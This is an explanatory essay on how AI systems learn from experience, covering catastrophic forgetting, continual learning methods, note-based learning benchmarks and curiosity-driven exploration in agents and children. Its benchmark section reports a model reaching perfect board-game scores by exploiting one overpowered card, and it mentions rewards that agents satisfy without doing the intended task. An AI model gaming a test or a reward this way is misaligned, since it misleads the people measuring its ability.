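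Comparing released models can't show whether practice on checkable tasks improves open-ended work, because companies also train these models on people's ratings of open-ended answers. If a new model writes better essays, the ratings may be the reason. A better test would start with two copies of one pretrained model, give only one of them practice on checkable tasks, and have experts judge both copies' research plans without knowing which copy wrote which plan.

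### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world if they are to go far beyond human ability. Imitating people can make a system competent at most things, but new theorems and technologies aren't in the data because nobody has found them yet. Human ratings also limit what a system can learn, because if an expert judges plans before anyone has tried them, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates.

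Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to argue that an AI system would have to run experiments to get past the ideas of the people it learned from. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on people of 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. Sutton has also made the point with a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

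Their proposed agent would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and its reward would come from measured results. A health assistant, for example, might get its reward from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would choose the goal, and a neural network would combine the measurements into a reward. The network would be corrected over time based on how satisfied the user was.

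There is good evidence for part of this. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go without any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games. In mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

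The health assistant is a much less convincing example because it faces every obstacle that games avoid. One user provides one life's worth of data, the benefits of a habit may take years to appear, and heart rate is a stand-in for health, as points were for winning the boat race. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, which may slow AI's improvement. On rewards, they say an agent could notice when people are unhappy and adjust before much harm is done, though they don't claim this is guaranteed. That seems reasonable for harms people notice quickly, but less so for advice that turns out to be bad a decade later.

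Both men have since started companies. Sutton's Oak Lab is working on agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to use no human data, though the essay allowed for some. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, which has invested in Silver's company, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its "superlearner" will work out everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs by itself.

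Ineffable's seed round in April 2026 was Europe's largest and valued the company at $5 billion. By September it had hired six "cofounders", according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Its head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, previously led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable will train on Google Cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

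### Why most developers start from human data

The main reply to Silver is that RL works best on a model that has already learned from human data. A model with random weights produces random tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance of it writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in $10^{50}$. All 16 attempts at every problem would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the model would never start learning. Pretraining gets it to the point where some attempts succeed. Mathematics problems don't get easier when the model is weak, but AlphaZero could learn without pretraining because it played against itself, so one side could win even when both played terribly.

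The compute figures fit this account. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. By 2025, though, developers were quickly increasing the RL share. The publication Transformer describes this training as refining how models reason over what they learned in pretraining, rather than teaching them about the world from scratch.

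The mathematical results of 2026 show that a system can start from human data and still go beyond human knowledge, since models that learned from human text helped to prove theorems that no person had proved. Imitation alone probably wasn't enough, because current models also practise heavily against automatic checks. The Go results favour dropping human data, but Go has fully specified rules and each practice game takes almost no resources. Human data is most useful where practice takes a lot of resources or success is rare, which is true of most of what people do.

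Starting from human text may also make a system safer. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from what people have written. An agent that learns only from reward has no such starting point, so it depends much more on the reward being right, and the boat race shows how that can fail.

Ineffable could still prove this reply wrong. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 33% chance that Ineffable's first result will be in games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will be in mathematics, and a 23% chance that Ineffable will have published nothing by the end of 2028. Another win at a game would add little to what AlphaZero showed in 2017. A system that taught itself advanced mathematics without reading any would be much stronger evidence for Silver's view.

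## Learning that continues after training

AlphaZero could have kept playing against itself indefinitely, but its developers ended the training, and the program learned nothing from its match with Stockfish. Language models also stop learning when a company releases them, while people never stop. Rich Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning was continual.

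Continuing to train a released model damages its old abilities, and a network that trains for a very long time can lose the ability to learn anything new. So developers mostly leave the weights unchanged and let the model keep notes. The main dispute is about how much a model can learn from notes alone.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A network spreads what it knows across its weights, so one weight helps with many abilities, and changing it for one can spoil the others. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

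$$\text{answer} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model has learned to do this with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training on B leaves $w_2$ unchanged and raises $w_1$ to 3. The model now gets B right but outputs 4 on A instead of 2.

The model could have solved both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 fit them exactly. But training lowers the loss only on the current data, and lowering it on B's data doesn't require changing $w_2$.

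In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers. When they then taught it to add 2, it quickly forgot almost everything from the first lesson. Modern language models still forget in this way, and some evidence suggests that larger ones forget more, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, as AI companies do. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together gives weights of 3 and −1. A language model has trillions of tokens of old examples, so engineers have to guess which sample of them will protect everything its users care about.

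In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a method that doesn't need the old data while the network learns the new task. They called it elastic weight consolidation, and it has three steps:

1. Train on task A and save the resulting weights, $\theta^*_A$.
2. Estimate how much A depends on each weight $\theta_i$. The estimate, $F_i$, is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the probability the network gives to its answers:

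$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

3. Train on task B, but add a penalty for moving the weights that A depends on:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. $\lambda$ sets the overall stiffness. If $\lambda$ is 1 and two weights have $F$ values of 10 and 0.1, moving each by 1 from its old value adds 5 to the loss for the first and 0.05 for the second. Most of the learning for B therefore happens in weights that A hardly uses.

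In the two-weight model, A depends equally on both weights, so neither is spare. With a squared-error loss and $\lambda = 1$, the methods compare like this:

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A, then B with the penalty | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B mixed | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

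The penalty halves the damage to A but makes performance on B worse. It protects each weight separately, so it discourages raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount, even though that would leave A unharmed. Accounting for such combinations would take a number for every pair of weights, or more than $10^{23}$ numbers for the largest K2-Horizon model.

Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, works better in large networks because they have more spare weights. Kirkpatrick's team used it to teach one network ten Atari games in sequence. The network kept much of its skill at the earlier games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. But each new task adds more constraints on the weights. A frontier model would have to preserve everything it can already do, so it may have few spare weights left.

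### Networks that stop learning

A network can get worse at learning new tasks even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported training a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as two breeds of dog. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Dohare's team measured only the current task, so forgetting can't explain the decline, which they called loss of plasticity.

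Part of the cause is that some units in the network die. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If training makes the total negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training never changes them again. Other units become too similar to one another, and the weights tend to grow. A new network starts with small random weights and many different units, and long training gradually reduces that variety.

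Dohare's team proposed putting some of the variety back. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but adds a few steps after every update:

1. For each unit, update a running score of how useful it is. If $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections, the score $u$ becomes

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

2. Set aside any unit too new to judge.
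3. Choose a tiny fraction of the remaining units, those with the lowest scores. At a rate of 0.0001 per update, a layer of 1,000 units replaces one unit every ten updates.
4. Give each chosen unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, its score and its age to zero.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, a new unit doesn't change the network's answers at first. The zero weights also give it a score of zero, so without step 2 the algorithm would immediately replace it again. With these resets, accuracy no longer declined over the series of tasks.

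According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments measured how well the network learned new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones, so they don't establish that. The usefulness score may even cause forgetting. If a unit helps only with Portuguese and the network trains only on English for a month, the unit's score falls and the algorithm may reset it.

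### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The most popular way to update a language model without damaging it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Engineers freeze a grid of weights $W$ and train two much thinner grids, $A$ and $B$, whose product they add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many as $W$. The original weights are kept, so engineers can undo the update by removing the additions. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

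LoRA doesn't stop a model from forgetting while its added weights are in use. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley taught a small model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA. Their own method gave the model a large bank of memory slots, with each input using only a few. It trained only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned as many new facts as with the other two methods, and its score fell by 11%.

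Two Google projects changed the network's design. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network $M$ whose weights change while the model reads. In simplified form, the update for each new piece of text $x$ is

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,M - \eta\,\nabla \ell(M; x)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicted the new text, so surprising text changes the memory more than familiar text. The term with $\alpha$ lets old contents fade, and the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a hierarchy of layers, where some change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to preserve the old. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks.

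Ali Behrouz, who led the Nested Learning work, doubted it would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that such methods probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still prepare the data and decide what the model should learn from it, whereas a human learner has to work out what the problem is. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its developers didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings.

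A group at MIT took a step towards meeting Liu's requirement in 2025. In their system, SEAL, a model rewrites a passage into its own training examples, trains on them, and learns through RL to write examples that improve its later answers. Its accuracy on questions about a new passage, without access to the passage, rose from about 33% to 47%. But the researchers still chose the passages, and the model forgot earlier ones as the updates accumulated.

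### Keeping lessons outside the weights

A developer can avoid all of these problems by leaving the weights fixed and relying on in-context learning and saved notes. The lessons take effect at once and can't overwrite anything in the weights. Anyone can read, correct or delete them. Files also keep each user's lessons separate, whereas a model that changed its weights after every conversation could pick up racism from a few determined users.

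Models with fixed weights are also easier to test. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid.

Notes have their own weaknesses. The model has to reread them each time, and they help only if it recorded the right things. Some skills are also hard to put into words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated this in 2025 with an imagined saxophone school where each student gets one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Patel argued that nobody would learn to play this way, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

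In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel's analogy of teaching a student through written instructions understated what a model can do with notes. The instructions can run to millions of tokens, the teacher can return the student to the same state as often as they like, and a model can write a program to do what it can't learn to do itself. Patel also complained that the coding tool Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after summarising the session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, where the model would see it again. That would probably work, but only if someone had noticed that the reason was worth recording.

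The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, disagreed with Patel about the weights instead. He thinks people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which is close to RL. AI systems are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each attempt, but they are improving at both. On this view, training a model differs from training an employee only in degree.

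### Whether continual learning is necessary

Amodei has argued that AI may not need to keep updating its weights to learn. He told Patel in early 2026 that pretraining and RL give a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning is like learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He said a million tokens could be days of human learning. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 51 hours to read that much, or a little over six working days.

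Patel's example of what this leaves out was his video editor, who learns his preferences and the audience's over months. Amodei answered that a capable model could learn the same things by studying past edits, reading comments and asking questions. He said that in programming, few people complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of earlier decisions, and many jobs have no such record. Amodei thought this proved his point, since reading the record, where one exists, can replace months of learning.

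Amodei and Patel are both partly right. Amodei's argument applies to any job where the important knowledge is written down or a model can get it by asking. It is weaker for an editor's sense of timing, which the editor and Patel may both be unable to describe. Six months of full-time reading would also be about 20 million tokens, twenty times the million-token input that Amodei had in mind. He said that longer inputs are an engineering problem, while Patel noted that models often get worse at using very long ones.

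Amodei also thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but he claimed that trillions of dollars in revenue could come first.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the problem is much more fundamental. In an October 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital about their company, Oak Lab, Sutton said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. Jun Jin's point that nobody can prepare a robot for every drawer handle and worn gripper is a version of the same idea.

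The hypothesis implies that a learner that keeps updating can outperform the best fixed learner with the same storage. Suppose a learner can store only one number and has to predict tomorrow's temperature in a city where temperatures range from 0 to 30 degrees over the year. The best fixed number is around 15, which is wrong by 7 or 8 degrees on a typical day. A learner that replaces its number with today's temperature every evening will usually be off by 2 or 3 degrees, because its number only has to fit the current weather.

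This is a strong argument that an agent should keep updating something, but it doesn't show that the agent must update its weights. A model with fixed weights could predict just as well if today's temperature were in its input. The case for updating the weights is stronger when what has changed is too extensive or too hard to describe in notes, such as the feel of a worn gripper. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

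### A board game played ten times

If notes are enough, a model should get better at an unfamiliar task by repeating it and writing down what it learns. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, using a little-known card game of the same name in which the player crosses a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test. A model normally plays ten times and only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to explore. When the input grows too long, the software running the model condenses it into a summary, and the model has to save any other details in its notes.

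Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert player's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The models kept making the same mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds. Random play loses 3.5. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped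 more.

In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had done far better, reaching a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the damage and travel that make the game difficult. Epoch's best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch still banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game.

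A perfect score doesn't show that a model learned from practice, because it may have spotted the card while reading the rules before its first game rather than after several failures. A model that scores 15 on both its first and tenth tries hasn't improved, while one that goes from 4 to 9 has improved a great deal, though it still plays badly.

To separate the two, Epoch now compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of only two, in which the model knows it must score immediately. The difference is its learning score. In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. So models have started to learn from repeated play, but slowly. Running 18 playthroughs instead of ten made little difference. A model that starts near 21 has almost no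 room to improve its learning score. The score also doesn't measure how much experience the improvement took. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting actions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Epoch paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. It measured their learning differently, by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two. This may exaggerate their gains, since they knew the first ones wouldn't count. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, thought the test understated what the models could do. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategies, and it suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems right for measuring how models learn without help, but it means the scores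 are not an upper limit.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much AI agents improve while working on a single long task. The researchers collected 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, which take human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours. They could run their own tests at any time and submit work to a hidden judge that returned scores or comments.

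Across roughly 38,000 hours of work, each model's average best score so far followed the kind of S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with working time $t$ in place of compute:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the halfway time and $\beta$ is the steepness. The researchers call this a scaling law. The average $R^2$ is 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point out of 100.

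The average may not show what happens on individual tasks, where scores stay flat for hours and then jump. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and only 27 of its 224 attempts raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more.

Averaging alone could turn such jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose every task were all or nothing, and the agent solved each one at some moment $T$. The average score at time $t$ would then depend only on how many of the tasks it had solved by then:

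$$S(t) = S_{\max} \times P(T \le t)$$

The average across tasks would follow an S-curve, even though no single task would, if solution times were spread widely enough, with some tasks taking minutes and others many hours. If the logarithms of those times follow a logistic distribution, which is a common bell-shaped distribution, the average follows the researchers' formula exactly. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is a different curve that fitted almost as well, with a typical error of 0.398 points compared with 0.390 for the researchers' formula. Two other S-curves had typical errors of at most 0.404 points.

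The researchers acknowledge that the law holds only across many tasks, and that the fit improves as they average over more of them. They explain the law with a theory in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock other parts. If $x$ is the fraction of the score the agent has already earned, progress in logarithmic time is proportional to $x(1-x)$, so it is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to find. The theory may be true, but the smooth average isn't evidence for it, because many sudden, unrelated successes would produce the same curve. The formula is useful for forecasting an agent's average over many jobs, but much less useful for predicting whether another six hours on one job will improve the result.

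The researchers also report that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which all the models started with similar scores and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score, so the growth didn't come only from submitting more often. But models with similar first scores may still know different amounts. One that already knows more signal processing will also make better use of its second and third attempts, so some of the speed-up may come from training rather than from learning during the task.

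A separate experiment tested whether experience helped. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, either for 12 hours without a break or in six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so luck from repeated tries doesn't fully explain the difference. But the continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons, so it could have scored higher without the agent getting better at the tasks.

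Longer inputs, which Amodei hopes will provide more of this kind of learning, have had mixed results. On 42 of the EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token input than with 200,000 tokens. On Epoch's board game, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with the longer input, GPT-5.5 did 13.3 percentage points worse, and Claude Fable 5 did 11.9 points better.

Epoch's game is the stricter test of learning, because every playthrough starts from the beginning and the agent keeps only what it has written down or summarised. Eight practice games improved the scores of the best models of October 2026 by two to five objectives out of 21.

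## Curiosity and the exploration of unfamiliar environments

In Epoch's board game, models tried few of the available decks, even though they had eight practice games to experiment. A child with a new toy, by contrast, tends to press everything on it without being offered a reward. Psychologists call this drive curiosity. AI researchers build a technical counterpart called intrinsic motivation, in which the learner generates its own reward, for example for novelty or improved prediction.

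Intrinsic motivation should help most when ordinary reward is rare, as it is for an untrained agent that earns a point only for finishing a long task. Designers therefore add a second reward for exploring:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \, r_{\text{int}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ext}}$ comes from the task, $r_{\text{int}}$ comes from the learner itself, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts.

Curiosity can matter a great deal in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's DQN, which played more than half of 49 Atari games at roughly human level, scored zero on this one. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave an agent two extra networks. One had fixed random weights and turned each screen into a list of numbers, and the other learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were poor for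 screens unlike any the agent had seen, so the researchers used the prediction error as a reward. This led the agent to explore new rooms, and it beat the average human score without any demonstrations.

### Curiosity as a formula

Researchers have proposed many versions of $r_{\text{int}}$, and they produce different behaviour. The simplest rewards *prediction error*. The agent predicts a description $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ of what will happen next, acts, and compares the prediction with what did happen:

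$$r_{\text{int}} = e_t = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This agent goes wherever the world surprises it. As it learns to predict a place, the reward there shrinks and it moves on.

*Learning progress* rewards the fall in that error instead of its size:

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

An agent with this reward practises whatever it is currently getting better at, and ignores what it has mastered and what it can't improve at.

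*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If $p(\theta)$ is what the agent believed about the world before an observation $o$, and $p(\theta \mid o)$ is what it believes afterwards, the reward is the distance between the two:

$$r_{\text{int}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid o)\;\|\;p(\theta)\,\big]$$

Suppose exactly one of two levers opens a box and the agent thinks either is equally likely. Pulling one lever tells the agent which one works, a gain of one bit of information. Pulling it again teaches the agent nothing more. Flipping a coin the agent knows to be fair also teaches it nothing about the coin, even though nobody can predict how it will land.

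*State entropy* ignores prediction and looks at where the agent has been. If $p(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent has spent in situation $s$, the entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)$$

If an agent spends all its time in one of four rooms, the entropy of its location is zero. If it divides its time equally among the four, the entropy reaches its maximum of two bits. The reward therefore encourages the agent to spread its time over as many situations as possible. A novelty reward of $-\log p(s)$ for each visit has much the same effect, because entropy is the average of $-\log p(s)$.

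*Empowerment* measures control. It asks how well an observer could work out which action $A$ the agent took by looking only at the resulting situation $S'$, if the agent chose its actions to make this as easy as possible:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Four buttons give an agent two bits of empowerment if each switches on a different light, but none if they all switch on the same light or if each press switches on a light at random. An agent that seeks empowerment will pick up tools and avoid dead ends, because both leave it able to make more things happen.

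### The noisy TV

Some of these rewards make agents explore very poorly. For example, a room might contain a door that opens in an unfamiliar way and a television that shows random static. The agent's prediction error for the door halves each time it tries the door, but its error for the screen never falls because the static has no pattern to learn.

| Visit | Door: error | Door: fall in error | Screen: error | Screen: fall in error |
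|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will stay at the screen, where it earns 10 from ten visits. It would earn less than 2 from the door, however often it tried it. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns 0.5 and then 0.25 from the door and nothing from the screen. Once it understands the door, it earns roughly nothing from either and leaves the room.

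An agent rewarded for entropy will keep getting reward from a television that shows random pictures if it counts each picture as a new situation. An agent rewarded for information gain will lose interest once it has learned that the pictures are random. An agent rewarded for empowerment gets nothing from a screen it can't affect. If it has a remote control that switches to another random picture, it gets about one bit, because it controls whether the picture changes but not what appears.

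Learning progress looks like the best answer, but it has two weaknesses. Real errors fluctuate, so an agent needs many visits to tell a small improvement from luck. Some worthwhile subjects also show no improvement at first. If the errors run 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.6, the first four look the same as errors from random static, and the agent may leave just before it would have started to learn.

People are also drawn to noisy televisions. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues had volunteers find their way through a maze of 61 images by clicking one of three disks under each image. Three images were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the volunteers had to reach a goal five times. A region of 50 images served as the noisy television. It contained no goals and led from one image to another at random.

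The researchers arranged the maze so that in practice everyone found the same goal, but varied how much it paid. People whose goal paid only 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one. They kept returning to the random region and searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, though they knew nothing better existed. A model in which people seek novelty fitted their choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain.

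People do sometimes use learning progress to decide what to do. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose among several learning games, one of which was impossible to learn. People's choices depended partly on how fast they were improving. The maze volunteers were looking for money and had no way to measure their progress towards it, so novelty may have been their best guide.

### How children explore

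Much of the evidence on children comes from a toy that the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues call a blicket detector. The toy is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", touch it. The experimenter secretly chooses which objects work, so a child can find out only by watching or trying them.

In 2011 Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz used a similar toy to test whether preschoolers explore at random. They showed some children that every bead made the toy light up, and showed others that only some beads did. Then they gave each child two beads stuck firmly together. Children who had seen every bead work mostly put the pair on the toy. About half of those who knew that some beads failed ran a controlled experiment without being taught to. They stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the toy, then tried the other.

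In an earlier study, Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed children a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. When the experimenter pressed both levers at once, so that nobody could tell which lever raised which toy, children kept playing with that box even though a new one was available. When she pressed the levers separately, they preferred the new box. The children's interest seems to have depended on how much they still had to learn, which is closer to information gain than to novelty.

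Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable things are when they decide what to try. This makes sense if the aim is to find causes, because when something changes reliably in response to a child's actions, the child is probably causing the change.

Children sometimes do better at these tasks than adults. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues set a detector to light up only when two particular objects were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds worked out the rule from a few examples more readily than university students, who tended to assume that one object was enough. But adults in such studies usually see evidence that someone else has chosen. Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults run their own tests and found that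 they became much better at spotting rules that need two objects, although they still needed more tests to find these rules than rules that need one.

The same study tested a range of language models on the task. Some of the best came close to human accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently, and they had the same trouble with two-object rules. The models may share this difficulty because they were trained on text written by adults, who assume that effects have single causes.

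Exploring has a price, which Liquin and Gopnik describe as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting what one already knows. Suppose a familiar café is worth 1 point a visit, and an untried one has a one-in-four chance of being worth 3 and is otherwise worth 0. Someone with one day left in town should go to the familiar café, since the new one is worth only 0.75 on average. Someone with ten days should try the new one on the first day and then stick with the better of the two:

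$$\tfrac{1}{4}(10 \times 3) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0 + 9 \times 1) = 14.25$$

Always going to the familiar café gives a reward of only 10. Children have many days ahead of them and adults who bear the consequences of their mistakes, so they should explore more.

Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik note in *Beyond Rewards* that American children aged 3 to 8 choose uncertain options strikingly often, even when this loses them rewards that experimenters have told them to seek. Adults explore much less and pay more attention to the rewards they would lose. Adults also explore differently from children. In the online game *Little Alchemy*, players combine elements, such as stone and mud, to make new ones, such as clay. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* cites earlier work in which adults tried to make elements that would allow further combinations, an empowerment strategy.

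Vladimir Sloutsky at Ohio State University attributes children's extensive exploration to immature working memory. He thinks they can't yet hold a plan and filter out distractions, so their attention spreads widely. According to Ohio State News' *Kids' brains are built for distraction*, his team asked adults to play a decision game while listening for consecutive odd numbers in a stream of numbers. With their memory overloaded, the adults abandoned their strategies.

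Sloutsky's account probably explains some of the difference between children and adults in reward games. It explains the bead experiment less well, because distraction wouldn't lead children to test the beads separately only when the evidence is ambiguous. If Sloutsky is right, a machine could get much of the benefit of children's exploration from a shorter memory and some randomness. The bead experiment suggests that it also needs a way to detect what it hasn't yet learned.

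### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Until recently, researchers tested children and AI agents on different tasks, usually with only a few possible actions. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, tested both in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game like *Minecraft*. Players gather food and water, fight monsters, and make tools that let them collect new materials. The researchers analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, none of whom had seen the game. Each could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated aim and no score on the screen.

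The agents learned by RL from random weights. NovelD agents earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, as an approximation of information gain, and APT agents earned reward for state entropy. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with a reward for each milestone in the game, such as making a pickaxe, and added agents that pressed buttons at random. They trained 13 agents of each kind for a million steps, about 370 times as many actions as the average adult took and 770 times as many as the average child.

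Adults explored furthest and beat both kinds of curious agent, NovelD and APT, on every measure, including how many milestones they reached and how much of the map they visited. NovelD agents did about as well as children, except that they visited less of the map. APT agents did worse than children on nearly every measure.

APT agents also had lower state entropy than the other trained agents, even though they were rewarded for state entropy. The researchers attribute this to a version of the noisy TV problem. They measured entropy over a short description of the situation, such as what the player was facing and carrying, but the agent had to estimate it from a much more detailed view. In that view, the trees are in slightly different places every time, so the agent could earn reward for meaningless differences.

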